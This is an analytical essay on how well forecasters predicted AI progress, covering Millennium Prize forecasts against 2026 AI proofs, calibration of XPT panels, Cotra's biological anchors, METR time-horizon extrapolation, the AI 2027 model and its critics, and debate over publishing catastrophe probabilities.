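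Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster who also works on LEAP, gave 2%, 40% and 80% for the three dates. He explained his reasoning in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He took the question to count a problem as solved only when the Clay institute says it is. Under the institute's rules, a qualifying outlet must publish the solution, two years must pass, and mathematicians must generally accept the result. A problem could therefore count as solved by the end of 2027 only if the solution was published by the end of 2025, only months after LEAP asked, so Mayland's 2% was based almost entirely on the prize rules.

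On September 8, 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented an AI's solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which concerns whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. If the question had been whether AI would find a solution by the end of 2027, Mayland's 2% forecast would have a Brier score of 0.96. On his reading of the question, the answer for 2027 will almost certainly be no, in which case the forecast will score 0.0004.

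Even the 2030 question could still resolve as no. For a yes, a journal would have to publish the solution by the end of 2028, and the Clay institute would have to act promptly after the two-year wait. The institute had previously recognized only one problem as solved, the Poincaré conjecture, and it took seven years after publication to announce that the conditions for the prize had been met. A similar delay would put recognition of the Navier–Stokes solution in 2033 or later. The panel's 20% forecast would then earn a very good score of 0.04, even though AI had solved the problem more than four years before the deadline.

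Past cases gave Mayland little help. One problem has been solved in the 25 years since the prize began, which suggests a 4% chance per year, or about 12% over the three years in which somebody would have to publish a solution. Mayland rejected that rate because the problems are much older than the prize, about a century on average. One solution in roughly 700 problem-years gives the remaining six a combined chance of less than 1% a year, or about 2.5% over three years. Most of his 40% must therefore have come from his judgement about AI.

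A remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, influenced that judgement most. He said in early 2025 that the company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem, and Mayland had to decide whether this was serious or hype. Press reports suggested that Hassabis meant Navier–Stokes, which AI did solve about 20 months later, though at OpenAI. Mayland suspected that many panellists hadn't seen the remark, or that they had lowered their forecasts because of the fine print. The median of 20% can't show which, because it combines their beliefs about AI and about a committee.

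### Where the date of 2035 came from

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was the most famous of the Millennium problems. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day.

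Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that forecasters had still expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2035 a week earlier. The Hindustan Times gives the same date in *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, but attributes it only to "some forecasters". Zvi Mowshowitz traces it to Metaculus in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, where he reproduces the forecast from just before the announcement. As recently as July, the Metaculus date had been in the 2040s.

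A year earlier, in November 2025, a panel of related questions beside isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020) showed an even later median date for the Riemann hypothesis, December 2059, from 21 forecasters. This forecast is probably from the same series as the later one. If so, the expected date moved about 24 years closer in one year and was still nine years too late.

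A forecast date that moves steadily in one direction suggests that forecasters are reacting too slowly, since they could have predicted the next move and made it already. But with so few forecasters, much of the delay may come from people not updating old predictions. Zvi warns that many users don't keep theirs current, so the real expectation in November was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though still much later than 2026. If 11 of 21 people leave an old answer of 2045 or later unchanged, a simple median will stay at 2045 or later whatever the other ten believe.

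It is also easy to use the wrong forecast. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) also had a median in 2035 at one point, from 17 forecasters, but it covers any Millennium problem and requires the AI to work alone and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. Its median was December 2033 in January 2025 and later moved two years further into the future, while AI was getting better at mathematics.

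Differently worded questions on the same site could give almost opposite impressions. In January 2025, 182 people answering Metaculus's question *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* put the chance at 58%. Ten months later, 61 people forecasting the date of the next solution gave a 25% chance that it would come before October 2028. Someone could have cited the first forecast to argue that forecasters had foreseen the events of 2026, or the second to argue that they had not.

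Other forecasts were also far too low. Superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026, according to Williams. When someone asked Claude how likely a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was within a 40-day window, it answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. It later said its biggest error was failing to consider why anyone would ask. The question was some evidence that a proof might already exist.

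About a month before the announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao said that the proof might come around 2050, and many reports treated this as a failed prediction. Superinteressante's *Matemático da Anthropic prova Hipótese de Riemann, maior problema da matemática* (2026) gives a fuller and much looser version, in which Tao said that perhaps, with AI's help, humans would make progress on the problem by 2050, and added "who knows?" Late in 2025, Tao had predicted in Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* that within a few years AI would sweep through thousands of conjectures and solve some high-profile ones. That forecast included no probabilities, but it would have prepared a reader for 2026 better than the median forecast of 2059 did.

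A few people did name the right year. In December 2024, Matt Schwartz made an even-odds bet with the mathematician Daniel Litt that someone would prove the hypothesis by the end of 2026, and he won $200. In July 2026, the writer Myk published a story in which it was proved on November 21, one day later than the actual announcement. That date was probably luck, because the same story has somebody overturning Gödel's theorems the following February, and one date will be close if enough people publish them.

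### Many misses and one mistake

If these misses are treated as independent, they look like overwhelming evidence that AI forecasters are badly calibrated. Multiplying the probabilities given to the four AI outcomes in the XPT yields about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and about 1 in 500 for the experts. The results then favour the experts by a factor of about 65, compared with 3.7 from the Olympiad alone.

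But multiplying the probabilities is right only if the outcomes are independent, and the same chips, companies and training methods raised all four results. Suppose a forecaster gives a 75% chance to a slow trend, in which each of ten milestones has a 5% chance of arriving on time, and a 25% chance to a fast trend, in which each has a 90% chance. The forecaster should then give each milestone a probability of 0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 90%, or about 26%.

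If the trend is fast, about nine of the ten milestones will arrive. Someone who scores the forecasts one by one will find that events given a 26% chance happened 90% of the time, and will calculate that if the events were independent, at least nine would happen only about once in 22,000 tries. But the forecaster's own beliefs implied an 18% chance of at least nine. The forecaster was mildly wrong about the trend, and that single error affected all ten forecasts.

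Statisticians express this as an effective number of questions. If *n* forecasting errors are equally variable and each pair has a correlation of ρ, their average is only as reliable as the average of

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

independent errors. With a correlation of 0.5, twenty questions count as about two, and no number of further questions can bring the total above two.

Some direct evidence suggests that XPT participants shared a mistake. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares their assumptions with Epoch AI's estimates of two causes of progress.

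| Yearly growth | Superforecasters | Experts | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on training | 6–11% | 6–20% | 34–91% |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.2 to 1.6 times | 1.4 to 1.7 times | 1.6 to 4.5 times |
| Both combined, over three years | About 2 to 5 times | About 3 to 8 times | About 10 to 600 times |

The last row combines the other two. Someone who expected the resources behind AI to grow fivefold by late 2025, when growth of tenfold or much more was likely, would naturally have underestimated progress on all of MATH, MMLU and the Olympiad. Consistent with this, the experts assumed faster growth than the superforecasters and scored better on AI.

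This makes the record less damning, but it doesn't excuse everything. The XPT participants made their forecasts in 2022, and the LEAP panellists made theirs in 2025, after the first set of surprises. A second miss in the same direction, by people who could have learned from the first, is stronger evidence of a consistent bias than ten misses made on the same day. The Riemann forecast is more recent still. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results, including a proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis. The mathematician Jonathan Keating calls that proof "a colossal shock" in the Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. Six weeks after the release, the Metaculus date was still 2035.

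A simple way to correct a shared mistake is to assume a faster trend and raise every forecast at once, but the new forecasts then all depend on that trend. If progress slows, they will all be too high, even those from forecasters who did well in 2026. Traders may already have overcorrected. In the week after the Riemann proof, the market probability that somebody would settle P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. Zvi thought 5% had been too low but called the jump an overreaction.

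### What a good score says about AGI

The XPT's organizers had hoped to use short-run accuracy to decide whose long-run forecasts to believe. They divided participants into four groups by accuracy on the settled questions and compared the groups' estimates of the risk of various catastrophes by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

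Nobody knows how accurate the forecasts for 2100 are, so the institute could compare short-run accuracy only with people's opinions about the long run. It found that good and bad short-run forecasters hold similar ranges of opinion, so picking out the good ones wouldn't change the estimate much. This doesn't show that short-run skill fails to carry over to the long run, though some people read it that way. The comparison is also imprecise, because a score from 38 questions depends partly on luck, which pulls any correlation towards zero, and because many of those questions had nothing to do with AI.

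AI Digest's survey gives a similar result for questions about AI alone. Respondents who expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030 predicted faster progress on the tests than those who expected it later, but were about as accurate. The later group did slightly better, though the difference could be due to chance.

A group's better record can justify giving its forecast more weight, but weighting the forecasts can't produce an estimate outside their range. One XPT question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. Someone who trusted both groups equally would start at 5%. If the Olympiad result led that person to trust the experts 3.7 times as much as the superforecasters, the estimate would rise to 7.3%. If all four AI outcomes counted as independent evidence, it would rise to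 8.9%. More evidence of this kind could never raise it above 9%, although both groups underestimated the speed of AI progress and the right answer could be much higher. To justify a higher estimate, the person would have to decide how the groups' error about tests carries over to AGI.

People who agree about how AI will score on tests can still disagree widely about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a forecaster whose median date for AGI is around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued for timelines of several decades. They differ crucially in how much they think test results reveal about progress towards AGI, so a year of rapidly rising scores might not necessarily bring their dates closer together. RE-Bench, for instance, is meant to measure whether AI can do AI research. But its tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, unlike a real project with millions of lines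 of code, so an AI could match experts on it and still be unable to run a laboratory.

In mathematics, at least, AI can move quickly from doing well on tests to real achievements. Todd had expected a larger gap between FrontierMath problems, which have known answers, and problems that need new ideas, and gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. Within a year of reaching 40% on FrontierMath, AI had solved two Millennium problems. But a computer can check whether a proof is right, and most work can't be checked that way. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* says people in the industry had hoped that training on checkable subjects would make models better at everything else. During 2025 it became clear that models weren't improving in other areas to the same degree.

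The Riemann proof is unusually valuable evidence because people had said beforehand what it would mean. In Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve*, the number theorist Andrew Sutherland says that if an AI could prove the hypothesis, mathematicians' jobs would be "the least of our problems". Yudkowsky calls the proof the mathematical result that people most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. An advance prediction prevents people from deciding afterward that the feat was easy, but it doesn't make the theory behind the prediction correct. Williams points out that the ability to prove the hypothesis may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, and that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics while struggling to plan a wedding.

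How far someone should move their AGI date depends on which of these views they hold. According to Inc. Russia, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his probability of AGI before 2028 from 50% to 65% in late November, after a run of scientific results that included the Riemann proof. That change amounts to treating the new evidence as about 1.9 times as likely if AGI arrives before 2028 as if it doesn't. Someone who also started at 50% but thinks skill at proofs is weak evidence of skill at other work would hardly change their estimate.

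## What timeline models add to judgement

People can revise a forecast date by judgement alone, but building a timeline model requires them to write that judgement down as inputs and a rule for combining them. Anyone can then recalculate the date and see which input they dispute. But exact arithmetic can make a guess about one input look like a finding about the future.

### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report for Open Philanthropy is the best-known model of the early 2020s. It forecasts transformative AI, which Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) describes as AI that produces a transition as impressive as the Industrial Revolution. Such a system would probably need to be about as smart as people.

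Cotra's unit was the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on a computer. Training GPT-3, the most advanced model in 2020, took about 10²³ of them. Cotra estimated how many it would take to train transformative AI, and how quickly developers would close the gap. They could do so by spending more, by getting more computing for each dollar, or by finding algorithms that need less of it. In simplified form, the calculation is:

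years to wait = (log₁₀ needed − log₁₀ available) / orders of magnitude gained per year

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. If each year computing power triples and algorithms become twice as efficient, developers gain a combined factor of six, or 0.78 orders of magnitude, annually.

Cotra could estimate the growth rate from past trends, but nobody knew how much computation was needed. She took several guesses from biology, the "anchors" of the title. The lowest was the computation a human brain does while growing up, which is 10²⁴ operations at 10¹⁵ a second for a billion seconds. The highest was the computation done by all the nervous systems in the history of evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. Between them were an estimate based on the size of the human genome and several estimates for training a neural network about as powerful as a brain, which depended on how long the network must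 work before it gets feedback on whether it has succeeded.

Cotra then weighted the anchors by judgement. She gave 65% to the neural network estimates, 10% each to evolution and the genome, and 5% to the single lifetime. She kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that none of them would be enough. The result was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

The formula shows how much the forecast depends on the anchors. Suppose developers can afford 10²⁶ FLOPs today, and the amount needed is uncertain by eight orders of magnitude, from 10²⁸ to 10³⁶.

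| FLOPs needed | Wait at 0.5 orders a year | Wait at 0.75 orders a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁸ | 4 years | 2.7 years |
| 10³² | 12 years | 8 years |
| 10³⁶ | 20 years | 13.3 years |
| Spread | 16 years | 10.7 years |

Faster growth brings every date closer and narrows the spread between them, but someone who knew the growth rate exactly would still be unsure of the date by more than a decade. Cotra's lowest and highest anchors are 17 orders of magnitude apart, which is 34 years at the slower rate. The growth rate is the part of the model that rests on data, but most of the uncertainty comes from the other parts.

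### Pinpointing a date or bounding it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). The essay begins with an imagined conversation with the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose 1988 book *Mind Children* used a similar comparison with the brain to project strong AI by about 2010. Yudkowsky argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that the amount one needs is no guide to the other, and that the amount a computer needs depends on how well its designers understand the problem. He pointed out that Cotra's proposal would use ten trillion times as much computation as the single brain that earlier forecasters had used as their basis.

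He also thought 2050 was too late, because somebody would probably find a much easier method before developers could afford the hard one. He worried that a long, careful report full of alternative calculations would give the date more authority than it deserved, however many caveats it included. Astral Codex Ten found the arguments against biological comparisons and for sudden changes of method persuasive, but thought they mostly added uncertainty to the forecast.

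Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that much of this criticism targeted assumptions the report does not make. On his reading, Cotra did not have to assume that developers would reach transformative AI with 2020's methods. The model bounds the date but does not pinpoint it. It gives people who expect AI sooner for unrelated reasons no reason to change their minds.

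Karnofsky had already set out on his blog, Cold Takes, the conclusions he thought would hold even if many of the estimates were wrong. Within a decade or so, AI models would probably be comparable in size to the human brain for the first time. Within the century, computing would go from too scarce to run a model of that size to plentiful enough to meet even quite conservative estimates of what was needed.

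Karnofsky's claim is easier to defend than a median of 2052, but it is a different claim. It gives a reason to doubt that transformative AI must be centuries away, but little help in judging whether 2035 or 2055 is more likely. The lower bound is also weak, because developers probably passed 10²⁴ FLOPs in about 2022 and no transformative AI followed. The upper bound needs the extra assumption that once there is enough computation, somebody will know how to use it. People who quoted the report mostly quoted its median, the number that Karnofsky's defence supports least.

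### Which inputs were wrong

By 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thought the median was about twenty years too late. His *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) credits Cotra with foreseeing that AI would improve mainly through more computing power, when many critics doubted it. Alexander traces the error in the median to a single input, using a 2025 review by John Crox that compared Cotra's assumptions with Epoch AI's data.

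Cotra was fairly close on spending and the price of computing. She left out the lengthening of training runs, which added some growth. But she assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, and the measured rate was 200%, a tripling. Combined with a 3.6-fold yearly increase in computing power, this made the total growth about 10.7-fold a year.

In the simplified formula, the wait depends heavily on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. Suppose the amount needed is 10³⁵ FLOPs, twelve orders of magnitude above GPT-3. If computing power grows 3.6-fold a year, an annual algorithmic gain of 30% gives a wait of 18 years from 2020, and a gain of 200% gives less than 12.

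Cotra's 30% came mainly from one paper, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, on an image-recognition test. The computation required to match a 2012 program had fallen by a factor of 44 in seven years, a gain of about 72% a year. Cotra lowered this because researchers can optimize directly for a narrow test but can't yet do so for transformative AI. The adjustment was reasonable but went the wrong way. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks, where there is more left to discover, than on easy ones like that test, so even the unadjusted figure would have been far too low. Cotra had warned in the report that she had spent less time on this input than on the other main ones.

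Algorithmic progress may not be the whole explanation. In 2023 Davidson published a version of the model in which AI speeds up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. According to *Takeoff speeds update*, that version had total growth of about 2.5-fold a year, compared with a real figure of about 12-fold. Raising algorithmic progress from 30% to 200% closes only about half of that gap on a logarithmic scale, so other inputs must have been too low too.

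This kind of review was possible because the model was open. When the median date in a survey turns out to be wrong, nobody can trace the error to a specific input, such as a paper about image recognition. However, finding a wrong input does not prove that the right one would have produced a better forecast. A forecaster who had started with the faster rate and got a date in the 2030s might have found it implausible and adjusted something else, such as the weights. The anchors leave plenty of room for such an adjustment, and the published report doesn't show whether it would have happened.

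Yudkowsky was right that the date was too late, but the evidence for his reason is mixed. Much of the extra progress came from steady improvements that the model could have represented with a larger number. But Epoch AI finds that its index of AI capabilities has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. That looks more like a change of method, which a smooth trend fitted beforehand would have missed.

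### Extrapolating the length of tasks

Later models start from something measurable in current systems rather than from biology. The evaluator METR uses a set of mostly software tasks to measure an AI's time horizon, defined here as the length of task it completes with 50% success, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, the time until it reaches a given length is the number of doublings needed multiplied by the time each takes.

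METR first estimated that the time horizon doubled every seven months. In early 2026 it added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons* puts the new rate at tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months, although its author expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027.

The table starts with an AI that has a ten-hour horizon and shows how long it would take to reach longer horizons. In the last column, the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Forecasters call this growth *superexponential*.

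| Horizon needed | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 2.4 years | 1.2 years | 2.0 years |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 4.5 years | 2.3 years | 3.2 years |
| 100 working years | 8.3 years | 4.3 years | 4.5 years |
| Unlimited | Never | Never | 5.8 years |

METR's data do not settle how long a horizon an AI needs to replace a software engineer or a whole research team, or what shape the curve has, so a forecaster has to decide both. One argument for a superexponential curve is that an AI that outperformed people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling can never reach. But this assumes that such an AI will arrive within a limited time, which is close to what the model is meant to predict.

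The horizon also depends on the tasks used to measure it. On software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check, it is about 20 times longer than on METR's set, according to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. Its author had expected a factor of four. On tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies, the horizon is a half to a third as long as on METR's set. The longest and shortest of these horizons differ by a factor of up to 60, or almost six doublings. If the required horizon is a fixed number of hours, choosing different tasks can move the date by 21 months at the faster rate and by 41 months at the slower one.

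### The AI 2027 model and its critic

In April 2025 a small group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The group supported it with a timeline model that extrapolated METR's horizons and gave substantial weight to superexponential growth.

The most thorough criticism came in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* by titotal (2025), a blogger and computational physicist who found the model fairly simple, at about 300 lines of code. Much of the critique concerns the superexponential curve, which titotal thought lacked both a strong theoretical argument and a good fit to past data. The group released an improved version of the model shortly before the critique appeared, but titotal thought most of the objections still applied.

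If the first doubling of an AI's time horizon takes seven months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 7/(1 − 0.9) = 70 months. The measured starting horizon seems to anchor the forecast, but it does not affect this total. An AI that can manage only one-second tasks reaches an unlimited horizon in the same 5.8 years as an AI that can manage ten-hour tasks.

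The same rule implies that, ten doublings ago, a doubling took 20 months. That fits poorly with METR's original finding of a steady seven months, so anyone who uses the curve has to suppose that the acceleration began recently.

The AI 2027 team replied that their model was the least bad one available. Publishing it showed readers where the dates came from and let people like titotal find the mistakes. Other defenders added that anyone who ignores the model will act on some other picture of the future that is also untested, often an unstated assumption that nothing much will change. This is a good reply to someone who wants to assume long timelines by default, but it doesn't show that a formal model is better than an informal guess. Readers would have been better off without the economist Paul Samuelson's forecasts that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one, even though those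 forecasts had numbers and a method.

### Uncertainty that a simulation leaves out

Timeline models usually produce a wide range of dates. The forecaster gives each input a range of values, and a computer draws from those ranges thousands of times and plots the resulting dates. The spread reflects *input uncertainty*, which is doubt about which numbers to put into the equations, but not *structural uncertainty*, which is doubt about whether the equations are right.

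Suppose a forecaster is sure that AI needs a horizon of 100 working years and that doublings take a constant time, somewhere between five and nine months. Starting from a horizon of ten hours, a simulation would give waits of 6 to 11 years. This range leaves out some reasonable opinions. Someone who thinks each doubling will be 10% shorter than the last gets 4.5 years, and someone who thinks no finite horizon is enough gets no date at all. Running the first forecaster's simulation more times will not produce either answer. Farmer and Lafond's cost forecasts have the same limitation, but Farmer and Lafond could check the size of their errors on 53 technologies, while AGI forecasters have no past arrivals of AGI to check against.

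A forecaster can include several model structures and give each a weight. Cotra did this with the anchors, and the AI 2027 model allowed for both shapes of curve. This covers more possibilities, but the weights are credences like any other, and a structure nobody has thought of gets zero weight.

Forecasters can also adjust a model's output by hand. In August 2026, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project had a model that gave a 70% chance of fully automated coding by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%, partly to allow for unknown unknowns. Assuming a one in eight chance that something outside the model prevents automated coding until after 2035 gives roughly the same numbers, though no simulation produced that one in eight figure.

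Outside checks could help more. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions test the main assumptions of influential models of AI progress, publish how the results change when those assumptions change, and compare predictions with outcomes, as people already do for climate and economic models.

### Three routes to one date

The AI Futures Project came to share some of the doubts about task lengths. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) says that forecasting from them has "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows which task length corresponds to automated coding and people strongly disagree about the shape of the curve. The project's milestone, the *automated coder*, is an AI so good that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

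Their preferred replacement is *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at the leading companies. In the simplest version, the uplift minus one doubles at a constant rate. Daniel Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. The uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows the effect of changing one of these inputs.

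| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | Spring 2030 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |

The alternative values all come from the same post. Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at 4 in an April survey, while a METR study measured between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The 3.5 months is an estimate from staff surveys, and Kokotajlo chose five months partly out of respect for colleagues who felt that growth was slower. In the full version of the model, the required uplift is 32. These changes move the date by months or a couple of years, which is an improvement on a method that can also give "never". The starting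 value still depends mostly on how far one trusts people's impressions of their own productivity.

The team also extrapolated company revenue, and found that task length, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates for the automated coder. Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident. The agreement gives some support, but the three methods are far from independent, because they all use the same forecast of computing power and algorithms, and the same people chose the inputs. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that its members might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but Eli Lifland saw the output of the simple uplift model before settling his own uplift inputs.

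### A scorecard and five forecasts

*AI 2027* made many specific predictions that people could check against events. In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concluded that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace *AI 2027* predicted. By August the estimate was 70–90%. Todd ranked *AI 2027* among the most accurate recent forecasts. It underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

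Other predictions did less well. China was predicted to have merged its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, but there was no sign that it had. The chosen survey also showed the public caring much less about AI than predicted. *AI 2027 Tracker*, an outside scorecard from April 2026, rated 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track. It rated 4 as behind and the other 22 as still emerging or not yet testable. The success rate is therefore 51% if all 53 predictions count, or 87% if those 22 are excluded.

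This is a good record compared with most AI forecasts, but it is weak evidence for the model's most disputed assumption, because steady doubling and superexponential growth look almost the same over short periods. After 14 months, an AI that started with a ten-hour horizon would have reached 40 hours on the steady curve and 43 on the accelerating one. Measurement error could easily hide that difference, even though the accelerating curve becomes infinite less than five years later.

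The team's own dates also moved both earlier and later. The milestones in the table differ. A *superhuman coder* is somewhat stronger than an automated coder, and the *superhuman AI researcher* milestone is reached when a company would choose automated researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
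| Spring 2025 | Superhuman coder | | 2030 |
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| Spring 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

In spring, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) undid most of a delay that the team had introduced months earlier. For Lifland's first entry, the 2025 model gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder, and he moved it to 2030 to allow for mistakes that nobody had found. In August 2026 he thought events had justified the change. By November he expected a more advanced milestone in 2027, which makes the original model look better than the correction. Forecasters can know that a model probably contains mistakes without knowing which way to adjust it.

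The November revision followed a METR investigation of Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data and estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI's contribution to the research. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* story. Kokotajlo, the team member with the shortest timelines, had given such an acceleration about a 4% chance.

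The new estimate is directly relevant to the shape of the curve because AI that speeds up AI research is the main reason to expect accelerating growth. But readers can check little of it because, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%, including most of the evidence that METR found most convincing. Although the model's equations are public, readers largely have to trust METR on the input that did most to move Lifland's median by about three years.

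METR's range is also consistent with very different dates. Work that would have taken four years at the old pace takes about three years at 1.3 times that pace and 16 months at three times, even without further acceleration. Zvi, who already expected short timelines and was unsurprised by the report, still put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, because small differences in acceleration lead to large differences in timing.

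## Whether forecasters who lack knowledge should publish numbers

Kokotajlo and Lifland didn't have to publish their changing dates. De Finetti and Ramsey argued that people already have credences, but it doesn't follow that anyone has to publish them. Publishing a credence has its own effects. Journalists repeat the number, other forecasters see it before settling on theirs, and investors or governments may act on it. Publishing can therefore do harm even if the credence is reasonable, or be useful even if it is little better than a guess.

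### The argument against probabilities of catastrophe

The best-known objection concerns the use of such numbers in government. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic in three ways, and that all of them fail for the probability that AI will wipe out humanity.

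A forecaster can count similar cases, as insurers do. An insurer's estimate of a driver's risk might vary by 20% depending on which past drivers it uses, and that is accurate enough for business. People have compared extinction by AI with animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these comparisons helps much in judging whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

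A forecaster can also calculate the answer from a trusted model. This works for asteroids because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones that nobody has seen. Forecasters have no comparable model of technological progress or of how governments will respond to it.

That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, and a record of past success is not enough to justify relying on it. Someone with an excellent record of forecasting elections would not deserve belief if they announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year. In the XPT, the middle half of the AI experts gave probabilities of extinction by AI from 0.25% to 12%, and there is no track record for deciding which of them to trust.

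Forecasters' track records are especially uninformative about very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of everything they forecast. F always reports it. G does the same, except that G reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. If they answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it takes on the order of a hundred million questions before F is 95% likely to have the better logarithmic score. With the Brier score, it takes about a trillion.

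Those figures are so large mainly because F and G answer different questions, so luck affects their scores far more than the tiny difference in skill does. If they answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on events rarer than 1%. On each of these, F's expected advantage in logarithmic score is about 0.0025, with a standard deviation of about 0.05, so roughly a thousand such events would be enough to tell F and G apart. The Brier score requires about as many. But nobody has a thousand settled questions about catastrophes, so the objection still holds in a weaker form.

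The last step of the argument is that a government owes people an explanation when it restricts their freedom, unlike someone who publishes odds on a horse race. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that the state should not restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a restriction on releasing AI models openly, which would hurt the people and companies that benefit from open models. If the forecaster can't explain the number, the official who relies on it can't either. They therefore put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions.

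This last step is the easiest to dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor also write that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk, which is also a forecast about something unprecedented. One of their readers objected that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. The duty to justify coercion also seems to fall more on policymakers than on forecasters, since publishing "10%" does not coerce anyone.

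Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to these probabilities as research or as a help to private decisions, and they do not ask forecasters to stop publishing. They also do not object in principle to probabilities for one-off events. They say they largely agree with Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, which defends such probabilities for questions like whether people will land on Mars before 2050. When they reissued their essay in October 2026, they added that making forecasts quantitative is generally good. Narayanan advises LEAP and considers it extremely valuable.

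### How much of it applies to AGI dates

Narayanan and Kapoor think people can usefully forecast milestones such as test scores and economic effects, because forecasters can build a track record on them. A track record is harder to build for AGI dates than for test scores, but easier than for extinction.

| Premise | Probability of an AI catastrophe | Date for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| No reference class | Comparisons such as animal extinctions are very remote | Earlier technologies are closer comparisons, but they give widely different answers |
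| No validated model | There is no accepted theory of how people would lose control of AI | Some inputs follow measured trends, but nobody has validated the step from those inputs to a date |
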